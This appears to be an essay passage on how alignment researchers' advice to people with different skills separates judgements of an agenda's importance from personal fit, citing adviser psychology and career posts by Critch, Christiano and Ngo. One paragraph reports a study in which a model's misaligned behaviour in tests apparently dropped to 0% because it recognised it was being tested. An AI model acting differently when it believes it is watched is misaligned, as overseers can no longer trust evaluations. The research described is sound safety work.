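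In the study in the last row, Danziger and colleagues asked students to recall a dilemma of their own or one on which they had advised a friend, and got 138 usable answers. Most of the dilemmas were about studies or careers. The advisers had been helping close friends or relatives, so people apparently give more idealistic advice even to those they know well. But Danziger and colleagues acknowledge that thinking about advice could also make idealistic examples easier to remember.

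These results don't show that advisers are wiser. Nobody knows whether the biology graduate should become a doctor, and someone who recommends 44 minutes of unpaid work may do so just because another person would be doing it. The participants were students, many of the choices were hypothetical, and none of the experiments asked researchers to compare research agendas.

### Good evidence and bad advice

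Danziger and colleagues also found that advisers put more weight than choosers on why people do things, and less on how. In a hypothetical decision about helping to distribute food to poor families, advisers thought of an average of 3.1 reasons to volunteer, which was the idealistic option, while choosers thought of 2.6. Both groups thought of about 2.3 reasons against, so the advisers hadn't simply overlooked the drawbacks.

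In the skill-swap test, an agenda's importance is mostly a matter of ends, and the game theorist's fit is mostly a matter of means. If the researcher gives means less weight when she advises him, her answer will depend more on what she thinks alignment needs. We can represent this by adding a weight, w, to the working formula:

value in the adviser's eyes = I × F^w

An adviser gives fit its full weight if her w is 1 and ignores it if her w is 0. Suppose she rates the importance of interpretability at 10 and cooperation at 8, and the game theorist's fit at 0.6 for interpretability and 0.9 for cooperation.

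| Weight on fit | Interpretability | Cooperation | Her advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 7.2 | Cooperation |
| 0.5 | 7.7 | 7.6 | Interpretability |
| 0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | Interpretability |

Her advice changes when w falls below about 0.55. The questioner wants to know which agenda she thinks is more important, and so would like w to be 0. Her answer would then follow her beliefs about importance, with no false no's. The game theorist would like w to be 1, because he bears the consequences of her advice. If he follows the advice in the last row, he will produce 6 instead of 7.2. So a lower w makes her answer better evidence about importance but worse advice.

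Thinking as an adviser may have a weaker effect in alignment than in the experiments. A graduate choosing between medicine and a high salary is weighing an ideal against money, but a researcher choosing between interpretability and cooperation can serve the same ideal in either. Practical concerns matter mainly when the agenda she considers more important would require years of retraining, a move or a pay cut.

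### A disputed explanation

Danziger and colleagues explain their results with construal level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about distant things. The distance can be in time or space, between oneself and another person, or between what is likely and what is not. An adviser is further from the problem than the person who has it, so on this theory she sees the purpose of an action more clearly than the steps it requires.

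The theory has done badly in recent replications. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026) tested it on 11,775 people with the help of 78 laboratories. Participants chose between an abstract and a concrete description of everyday actions, such as "securing the house" or "putting a key in the lock" for locking a door. People who imagined acting next year chose more abstract descriptions than people who imagined acting tomorrow, but by only 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original study. Distance in space or likelihood made no clear difference.

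The result for distance between people matters most here, because that distance separates an adviser from a chooser. Participants described the actions of a dissimilar person more concretely than those of a similar one, the opposite of what the theory predicts. This difference disappeared when Calderon and colleagues accounted for the more positive tone of the abstract descriptions. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference presentation, reported that 19 of 20 published studies of the theory failed to replicate in larger samples.

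Defenders of the theory dispute the multi-laboratory result. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary, attributes this result to inattentive participants, poor translations and confusing or weak ways of creating distance, and reports a new experiment in which distance in time did have an effect. Inattention is probably not the main problem, because Calderon and colleagues got similar results after excluding the 17% of participants who failed a comprehension check. They also found no evidence that the effects varied with language, though all the translations could have had the same weakness.

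Advisers may still be more idealistic than choosers even if the theory is wrong, and Calderon and colleagues did not compare advice with choice. But we would then have no good explanation for the difference, and so little basis for predicting whether an interpretability researcher would show it. I would also put less weight on the results that depend on priming. In the medical school study, some advisers first answered a series of questions about how to stay healthy, which was meant to make them think concretely. Only 45% of them then recommended medical school, about the same as the proportion of choosers who preferred it.

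### Advice that rests on one consideration

Older experiments suggest that advisers simplify. Kray and Gonzalez (1999), in *Differential weighting in choice versus advice*, gave 138 people a choice between two jobs, each better in one respect. Those advising an acquaintance were more likely than those choosing for themselves to favour the job that was better in the more important respect. Gonzalez suggests that other people's decisions seem easy partly because we see the one thing that matters most while they are struggling with the trade-offs.

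A later study of medical decisions gives some support for this. *Self–other differences in multiattribute decision making* (Von Gunten and Scherer, 2019) found that the difference between deciding for oneself and for others came from a subgroup of participants who always chose the option with the lowest risk of death. So some people reduce another person's decision to one consideration, but many don't.

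If the researcher does simplify, her advice depends heavily on which consideration she picks. In the example above, she would recommend interpretability if she thought only about importance, and cooperation if she thought only about fit. She might do either without noticing that she had left something out.

The last study by Kray and Gonzalez comes closer to the skill-swap test. A university was planning budget cuts that would force some students to change their major, and 170 students either decided for themselves what to do or advised another student in the same position. Students advising someone in a different department were more likely to recommend keeping the current major than students deciding for themselves were to keep theirs. Similarly, whatever her view of interpretability, a researcher could tell the game theorist to stick with game theory because people tend to give that advice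 to someone from another department. The questioner should therefore ask which consideration settled the researcher's answer, and what she would have said if the two agendas had been equal in that respect.

### Caution, approval and the wish to please

Dana and Cain think advisers tend to be too cautious when they have no money at stake. Sympathy for another person's loss is stronger than pleasure at their gain, and people expect more blame for a loss than credit for a gain. If the researcher persuades the game theorist to retrain and he then can't find a job, he may blame her. If he stays in cooperation and would have done more good in interpretability, neither will find out. She therefore has a reason to say no that has nothing to do with either agenda.

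This is hard to reconcile with the students who recommended seven years of medical school over a secure job. One possible explanation is that advisers recommend whatever the people around them admire, which is sometimes caution and sometimes boldness. *I can take the risk, but you should be safe* (2013) reports experiments that support this. Dana and Cain likewise note that people are bolder for others than for themselves about social risks, such as asking for a date, but more careful about health and safety.

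This explanation is less encouraging for the skill-swap test than Danziger's. If she recommends what her colleagues admire, and her colleagues are interpretability researchers, her "yes" may reflect their values more than her own assessment.

The evidence for a general bias towards caution has also weakened. Dana and Cain relied on a meta-analysis of 18 studies. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney's *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (2019) combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference between decisions for oneself and for others, although the subject of the decision and how it was presented mattered. Mayiwar's *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* reports four preregistered experiments with professionals, including financial advisers and hospital leaders, which also found almost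 no difference. These studies concern risk, so they don't contradict the findings on idealism. But a questioner who routinely assumed that the researcher was being too cautious would often be wrong.

Advisers also respond to what the other person seems to want. In one version of the assignment study, Danziger and colleagues told advisers which partner the student preferred. When the student preferred Adam, 70% of advisers recommended him, compared with 50% when the student preferred Ben. The game theorist should therefore not reveal which agenda he likes until he has heard her advice.

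The same advisers rated how strongly they would urge the student to reconsider the other partner. Those who disagreed with the student's preference averaged 9 out of 10, and those who agreed averaged 5.4. If the game theorist is already keen on interpretability, the researcher is unlikely to press him to look carefully at cooperation, although he may need that more than encouragement. The questioner can correct for this by asking her to make the best case for cooperation even if she recommends interpretability.

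If she wants recruits for her own group, admitting it may not help. Dana and Cain describe experiments in which advisers who disclosed a financial conflict of interest gave more exaggerated advice. The advisers expected people to discount what they said, and felt freer to be biased after giving a warning. People often didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. Someone who says "of course I'm biased, but you should really work on interpretability" could be exaggerating in the same way, although the conflicts in these experiments were financial and she may want only company.

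### Taking the other person's place

Asking advisers to imagine themselves in the other person's situation may make their advice more practical. Danziger and colleagues gave 81 students the medical school case. Before giving advice, some were asked to close their eyes and imagine what they would do in that situation, while the others imagined what they would advise. Of those who imagined what they would do, 54% recommended medical school, compared with 75% of the others. Advisers apparently don't put themselves in the other person's place unless someone asks them to. With only about 40 people in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 41 percentage points.

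Dana and Cain make a similar suggestion for different reasons. They think advisers should recommend what they would do themselves, and that people seeking advice may do better to ask "What would you do?" than "What should I do?"

Before she answers, the researcher should ask what she would do in the game theorist's place. If she imagines facing the choice with her present skills, she will pick interpretability because she is good at it, which is the bias the test is meant to remove. She needs to keep her own beliefs about what alignment needs but imagine having the game theorist's training, salary and obligations. Would she then really give up a post in economics and spend two years learning to work with neural networks?

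If the questioner wouldn't advise the game theorist to switch to interpretability, she should ask herself whether that is because of what he would lose, such as two years of publications, or because she doubts that interpretability is important enough to justify the loss. Thinking as an adviser makes her give more weight to how well the work fits his skills, so she should first write down how much more important she thinks interpretability is than his current work. She then has a record of her view on importance, as well as advice the game theorist could follow.

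If a researcher sincerely overrates interpretability, imagining herself in a differently skilled colleague's place won't help much, because she would still hold the same beliefs. Considering the opposite may work better. In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston had people with strong views on the death penalty read research on whether it deters murder. They told some to ask at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. This reduced bias more than telling people to be fair did.

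The researcher could take the last experiment that raised her opinion of interpretability and ask what she would have concluded if it had failed: that interpretability was less promising, or that the experiment was badly designed. If she would have blamed the design, the success should have raised her opinion less.

She may also search for evidence more fairly as an adviser. Danziger and colleagues cite work by Jonas and Frey, who found that after making a preliminary decision, people choosing for themselves are more likely than advisers to look for information that confirms it. But the researcher chose interpretability years ago, and most of what she has read since is probably about it. Advising the game theorist can make her search fairer only if she does some new reading before she answers him.

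## What alignment researchers have advised people unlike themselves

Alignment researchers often advise strangers on what to work on, in career guides, blog posts and comment sections. When the strangers have different skills from the researchers, the advice is in effect an answer to the skill-swap test. Advisers tend to mix reasons about the agenda with reasons about the person, and readers sometimes mistake one kind for the other.

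### Critch and Christiano on who should work on alignment

In 2021, Andrew Critch, a mathematician at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, about processes such as wars and economies that continue in much the same way whichever people or machines carry out the parts. He thought AI could make some of these processes deadly, and wanted more researchers to study them. In the discussion that followed, he complained that whenever he said alignment "isn't the most valuable thing on the margin", alignment researchers heard him say that they shouldn't work on it, and replied that it was the most valuable thing.

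Critch named Paul Christiano, an influential alignment researcher, as an example. Christiano thought some of Critch's wording had invited the misreading. Critch had written that "marginal deep-thinking researchers" should not go into making alignment cheaper, easier or better, which is close to telling people not to work on it. Christiano hadn't taken this as advice to himself, and said he would mind being given such advice much less than he would mind a CHAI researcher telling CHAI's students to stay away. He also said he wasn't really claiming that alignment was the most important thing to work on.

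Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about alignment, prompted the exchange by comparing alignment research with coordination research. The table sorts what the three men said.

| Speaker | Statement | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Critch | Alignment isn't the most valuable thing on the margin | Importance |
| Critch | Additional deep-thinking researchers shouldn't go into making alignment easier | Who should do the work |
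| Christiano | Alignment is among the best ways to deal with misaligned AI, but not necessarily the most important work | Importance |
| Christiano | What CHAI's students hear matters more than what he or Shah hears | Who should do the work |
| Shah | All else equal, technical research currently does more good on alignment than on coordination | Importance |
| Shah | For any one person, it matters more which topic interests them | Who should do the work |

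Even if Critch's first statement is true, Christiano's fit for his own topic may be reason enough for him to stay with it. But telling a student who would be equally good at either topic that one is more important amounts to advising them to choose it, so Christiano was right to care most about what students hear.

Critch wondered whether he should encourage people to work on both problems, to give those worried about AI more ways to make a difference professionally. Christiano agreed that this would probably meet less resistance. Readers would also learn less from it, because someone who ranked alignment first could give the same advice.

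Shah once answered Critch by defending alignment as the more valuable topic. He later felt less need to, because Critch had convinced him that knowing which topic was better on the margin wasn't very important. That conclusion is sensible if people's interests affect their output far more than their choice of topic does. It also means that Shah's advice to any particular person would reveal very little about which topic he thought more important.

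### What Critch had recommended earlier

Christiano was also remembering Critch's earlier post, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020). In it, Critch gave ten research areas scores out of ten for how helpful they were in preventing AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. He separately scored how much a researcher concerned about that risk would learn from each area and how neglected it was. He used "alignment" narrowly, to mean getting an AI system to do, or try to do, what a particular person or institution wants.

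Critch called contributions to alignment in this sense "generally unhelpful to existential safety". He expected them to speed up the release of powerful systems and so leave less time for international treaties. His claim is about how important the work is, regardless of who does it. Christiano objected in the comments that if developers can control what their systems are trying to do, fewer systems will competently do things that nobody wants.

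Christiano separated importance from fit more sharply than anyone else in the discussion. He considered improving institutions before AI arrives one of the most important ways to make the world better, but he didn't think computer scientists were the best people to do it. He could therefore advise a good administrator to work on institutions and a programmer to work on alignment without changing his view of how important either is. Since he didn't claim that alignment was the most important work, advising the administrator to work elsewhere wouldn't count against him.

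Critch's marks for the area he knew best are a useful check on him. He wrote at greater length about agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they decide, partly because he knew more about it. He gave it only 3 for helpfulness, against 8 for interpretability. This is the opposite of what we would expect from a disguised fit claim. (He did rate agent foundations the most educational of the ten, so his own field didn't come off badly on every count.)

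His strongest recommendation was for human–robot interaction, an area outside his own work that he said "pretty much everyone should switch into". He thought the world would be better off if most AI researchers did so, because it would force them to think about real people. But he gave it 6 for helpfulness, lower than interpretability, accountability in machine learning or computational social choice, which studies how algorithms can combine many people's preferences into a decision. These judgements are consistent because he was comparing human–robot interaction with ordinary AI research. A researcher can therefore recommend an agenda to everybody without considering it the most important one.

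Critch also called interpretability a safe and valuable career move for "any up and coming AI researchers". Of the examples here, this comes closest to a "yes" that supports a claim that the agenda is important, because he wasn't promoting his own specialism, his advice didn't depend on the listener's training, and he rated interpretability joint highest for helpfulness.

Critch expected his advice to become outdated. Multiplying his scores for helpfulness and neglect gives a crude estimate of how much the next researcher would add. Critch doesn't do this himself, and he calls the scores entirely subjective.

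| Area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 | Product in 2020 | Product in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 | 56 | 40 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 | 48 | 16 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 5 | 4 | 35 | 28 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 4 | 3 | 24 | 18 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 7 | 24 | 21 |

On these figures, interpretability is a better choice than computational social choice in 2020 but a worse one in 2030, although Critch thinks it is equally helpful in both years. He expected companies to take up interpretability for their own purposes.

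Critch sometimes recommended an area mainly for what people would learn there. He gave multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several AI systems to interact, only 2 for helpfulness but 6 for educational value. A few months later he described it as a promising place for researchers concerned about extinction to start thinking about RAAPs and to learn from the people already in the field. This advice is consistent with those scores, so it doesn't imply that he had come to see the area as more important. Someone who is advised to work on an area should ask whether the adviser expects the work itself to help or expects it to prepare them for something else.

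All of this advice dates from 2020 and 2021. According to his forum profile, Critch is chief executive of Encultured AI and spends about a day a week at CHAI. We can't tell from his job how he would rate the ten areas today.

### Ngo's advice to newcomers

Richard Ngo, who left engineering for philosophy, later told newcomers to get to work on neural networks. He had studied computer science and philosophy, then spent two years as a research engineer on DeepMind's safety team. He found debugging code and scaling up experiments unexciting, and his philosophical work on AI safety was better than his engineering even while he was employed as an engineer. So he began a PhD in the philosophy of machine learning. He wrote that he could not plausibly have become a world-class engineer or research scientist, but hoped he could become a world-class philosopher.

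Ngo's claim is openly about fit. He didn't say that alignment needed philosophers more than engineers, and he acknowledged that plenty of people had the skills he lacked. He concluded that advisers should give personal fit more weight, but he also explained, more clearly than most advisers do, how his advice might fail for people unlike him. He suspected that he was less conscientious than the people around him, and so might overestimate how much passion matters to people who find it easier to make themselves work.

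One commenter drew the opposite lesson from his own career. He turned out to be good at things he had no training in, and thought he would have explored more if he had paid less attention to fit at the start. Ngo welcomed the counterexample and called such advice "inherently overfitted to my experience".

In *AGI safety career advice* (2023), Ngo advised people to choose work mainly by personal fit. He thought the difference between a great fit and a mediocre one "swamps other differences" between most pairs of jobs in AI safety. If a great fit counts as 2 and a mediocre one as 0.5, the worse-fitting job would have to be more than four times as important to be the better choice. Someone who believes this would usually advise a game theorist to work on game theory, even if they thought interpretability was more important.

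He wrote that people from physics and mathematics often don't realise how much shallower deep learning is than their own subjects, and so plan to spend a long time on theory first. First-year undergraduate mathematics is enough to begin research, though they will need to be able to code. He told even theoretically minded newcomers to work with models regularly, and to assume that conceptual research is useless until it leads to code or theorems. This advice on becoming productive supports a higher estimate of a physicist's fit for empirical work, but it is not evidence about whether that work matters more than the alternatives.

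Ngo made his claims about importance in a separate part of the guide. He listed three directions as the most promising:

- scalable oversight, which uses powerful models to help people supervise other models
- mechanistic interpretability
- alignment theory

He also listed some that he thought newcomers overrated, including cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Stuart Russell defends in his book *Human Compatible*. These judgements apply to any reader, so they are better evidence of what he thought important than his advice that people choose work that suits them.

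Within scalable oversight, Ngo most often recommended work on debate, in which AI systems argue and a human judges, because he found it the easiest method to reason about. He added that others seemed to agree, since more papers built on it. Ease of reasoning is a good reason to choose a topic, and debate may well be the easiest method for most people. But Ngo was at first judging by his own fit with the method, and a newcomer who found a rival method easier would have no reason to follow his recommendation.

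Ngo may have written *What just happened?*, a more recent essay whose author has a career matching his. If so, his views have changed. The author argues that the future could go in so many ways that people can easily invent reasons why their own research helps on the margin, and that they tend to focus on the possibilities that suit them best. He no longer believes that any widely used definition of "alignment research" identifies work that is robustly good for the world. He is also excited about agent foundations as a way to align systems built from neural networks.

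By the essay's own argument, that enthusiasm deserves some suspicion, since agent foundations is a convenient thing for a philosopher to believe in. Asking whether Ngo would recommend it to an engineer wouldn't help much, because he would probably tell most engineers to do something else no matter how important he thought agent foundations was. In 2023 he wrote that alignment theory seems to require exceptional mathematical skill, a deep understanding of machine learning theory and nuanced philosophical intuitions.

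### Advice for people who already agree

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on complete reverse-engineering and encouraged more researchers with much the same skills as its own, in industry and academia, to make the same change. It advised them to find a task on today's models that tracks progress on a practical safety problem, and to try the simplest methods first.

Google DeepMind's team thought interpretability researchers were the best people for a project at Anthropic that wasn't really interpretability, because they had learned to work with model internals. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had fallen to 0%, apparently because it had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this recognition and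 subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%.

This supports a claim about fit, though perhaps a weaker one than the team intended. The best method used a single pair of contrasting prompts, and an outsider could learn it quickly. Sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a network's activity into more readable parts, did no better despite years of specialist effort. Specialists may have more of an advantage in checking the result, since subtracting anything from a model can change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to tests.

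Advice to similar people can also show what an adviser thinks is important, sometimes more clearly than the skill-swap test does. Suppose an interpretability researcher has a fit of 1.5 for complete reverse-engineering and 1.2 for practical safety problems. Since fit favours staying, anyone who tells this researcher to switch must believe that the practical problems are more than 1.25 times as important. If the same adviser sent a game theorist to cooperation research, fit would explain the advice. The team stresses that its skills transfer well, so the two fits may be nearly equal, and its advice would then imply only that it considers practical problems somewhat more important. It doesn't claim that reverse-engineering is useless or should stop.

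The team's advice supports the claim that practical safety problems matter more than reverse-engineering. It doesn't support the claim that interpretability matters more than other alignment agendas, and the team doesn't make that claim. Wiblin introduced Nanda as believing that the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead. Two years earlier, Ngo had put Nanda's guide to the field first among the ways he recommended for newcomers to learn empirical research.

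The team also had some evidence that didn't depend on anyone's advice. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and then gave them a lower priority. For example, it had predicted that detectors built from them would work better on unfamiliar data, and this turned out to be mostly false. Its researchers had just become experts in the technique, so they had every reason to find it important. They think they would have struggled to reach their conclusion confidently without a task on which the technique could fail.

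The team speaks to researchers who share its goals. Another alignment researcher was blunter. In caveats to an interview about how to choose projects, he told people who didn't like his research to ignore his advice. He favoured picking up an existing agenda and making fast progress on it, because he thought at least some agendas were promising and too few people were carrying them out, so one person working quickly could perhaps double the good work on one of them. He said this was the wrong approach for readers who doubted either point.

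His caveat excluded people who disagreed with him, whatever their skills, so a brilliant programmer who thought existing agendas hopeless should have ignored his advice. That supports neither a claim that the work is important nor a claim that it fits particular skills. But naming the beliefs his advice depended on was useful, because a game theorist can decide whether he shares them much more easily than he can guess how an adviser weighed importance against fit.

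### How far to trust published advice

These cases are hand-picked and probably make the field look better than it is. People who write at length about how to choose research have thought more than most about the difference between what matters and what suits them, and researchers who have never considered that difference are less likely to publish advice that shows they haven't.

The wish to recruit influences much of the other advice, including the Google DeepMind team's call for readers to work on its approach. Critch's high rating of interpretability, which wasn't his field, is therefore more informative than the same rating from an interpretability researcher would be.

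Courtesy has the opposite effect, because it keeps unfavourable judgements private. Critch admitted he was somewhat nervous about criticising alignment research on a forum devoted to it, and apologised to anyone he had offended. *What just happened?* describes how its author strongly downvoted a post that discussed challenging the AI companies, apparently out of fear that alignment researchers would alienate OpenAI. If researchers hold back like this, too few will say publicly that an agenda isn't worth joining, and a reader who counts recommendations will overestimate how highly researchers regard one another's work.

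Researchers who give up on an agenda also tend to stop advising people about it. *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on getting AI systems to reveal what they know, realises she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, produces some small results and feels he is making progress, though in the essay's view he has made none. A student who later asks for advice about technical alignment will probably meet Bob, although Alice may better understand why her problem is hard. The essay allows that the easier work might still be the right work, but Bob's enthusiasm doesn't show that it is.

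Nobody seems to have measured how often alignment researchers fail the skill-swap test, but a small survey could. By a rough estimate, 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety. A random sample of about 80 would be enough to estimate the failure rate to within ten percentage points if everyone in it claimed that their own agenda was the most important. Many won't, and only people who make that claim can fail, so the survey would need to approach more people. It should also describe the differently skilled person in detail and ask half of the sample for their advice before asking which agenda matters most, because somebody who has just ranked interpretability first may recommend it to a game theorist only to avoid contradicting themselves.
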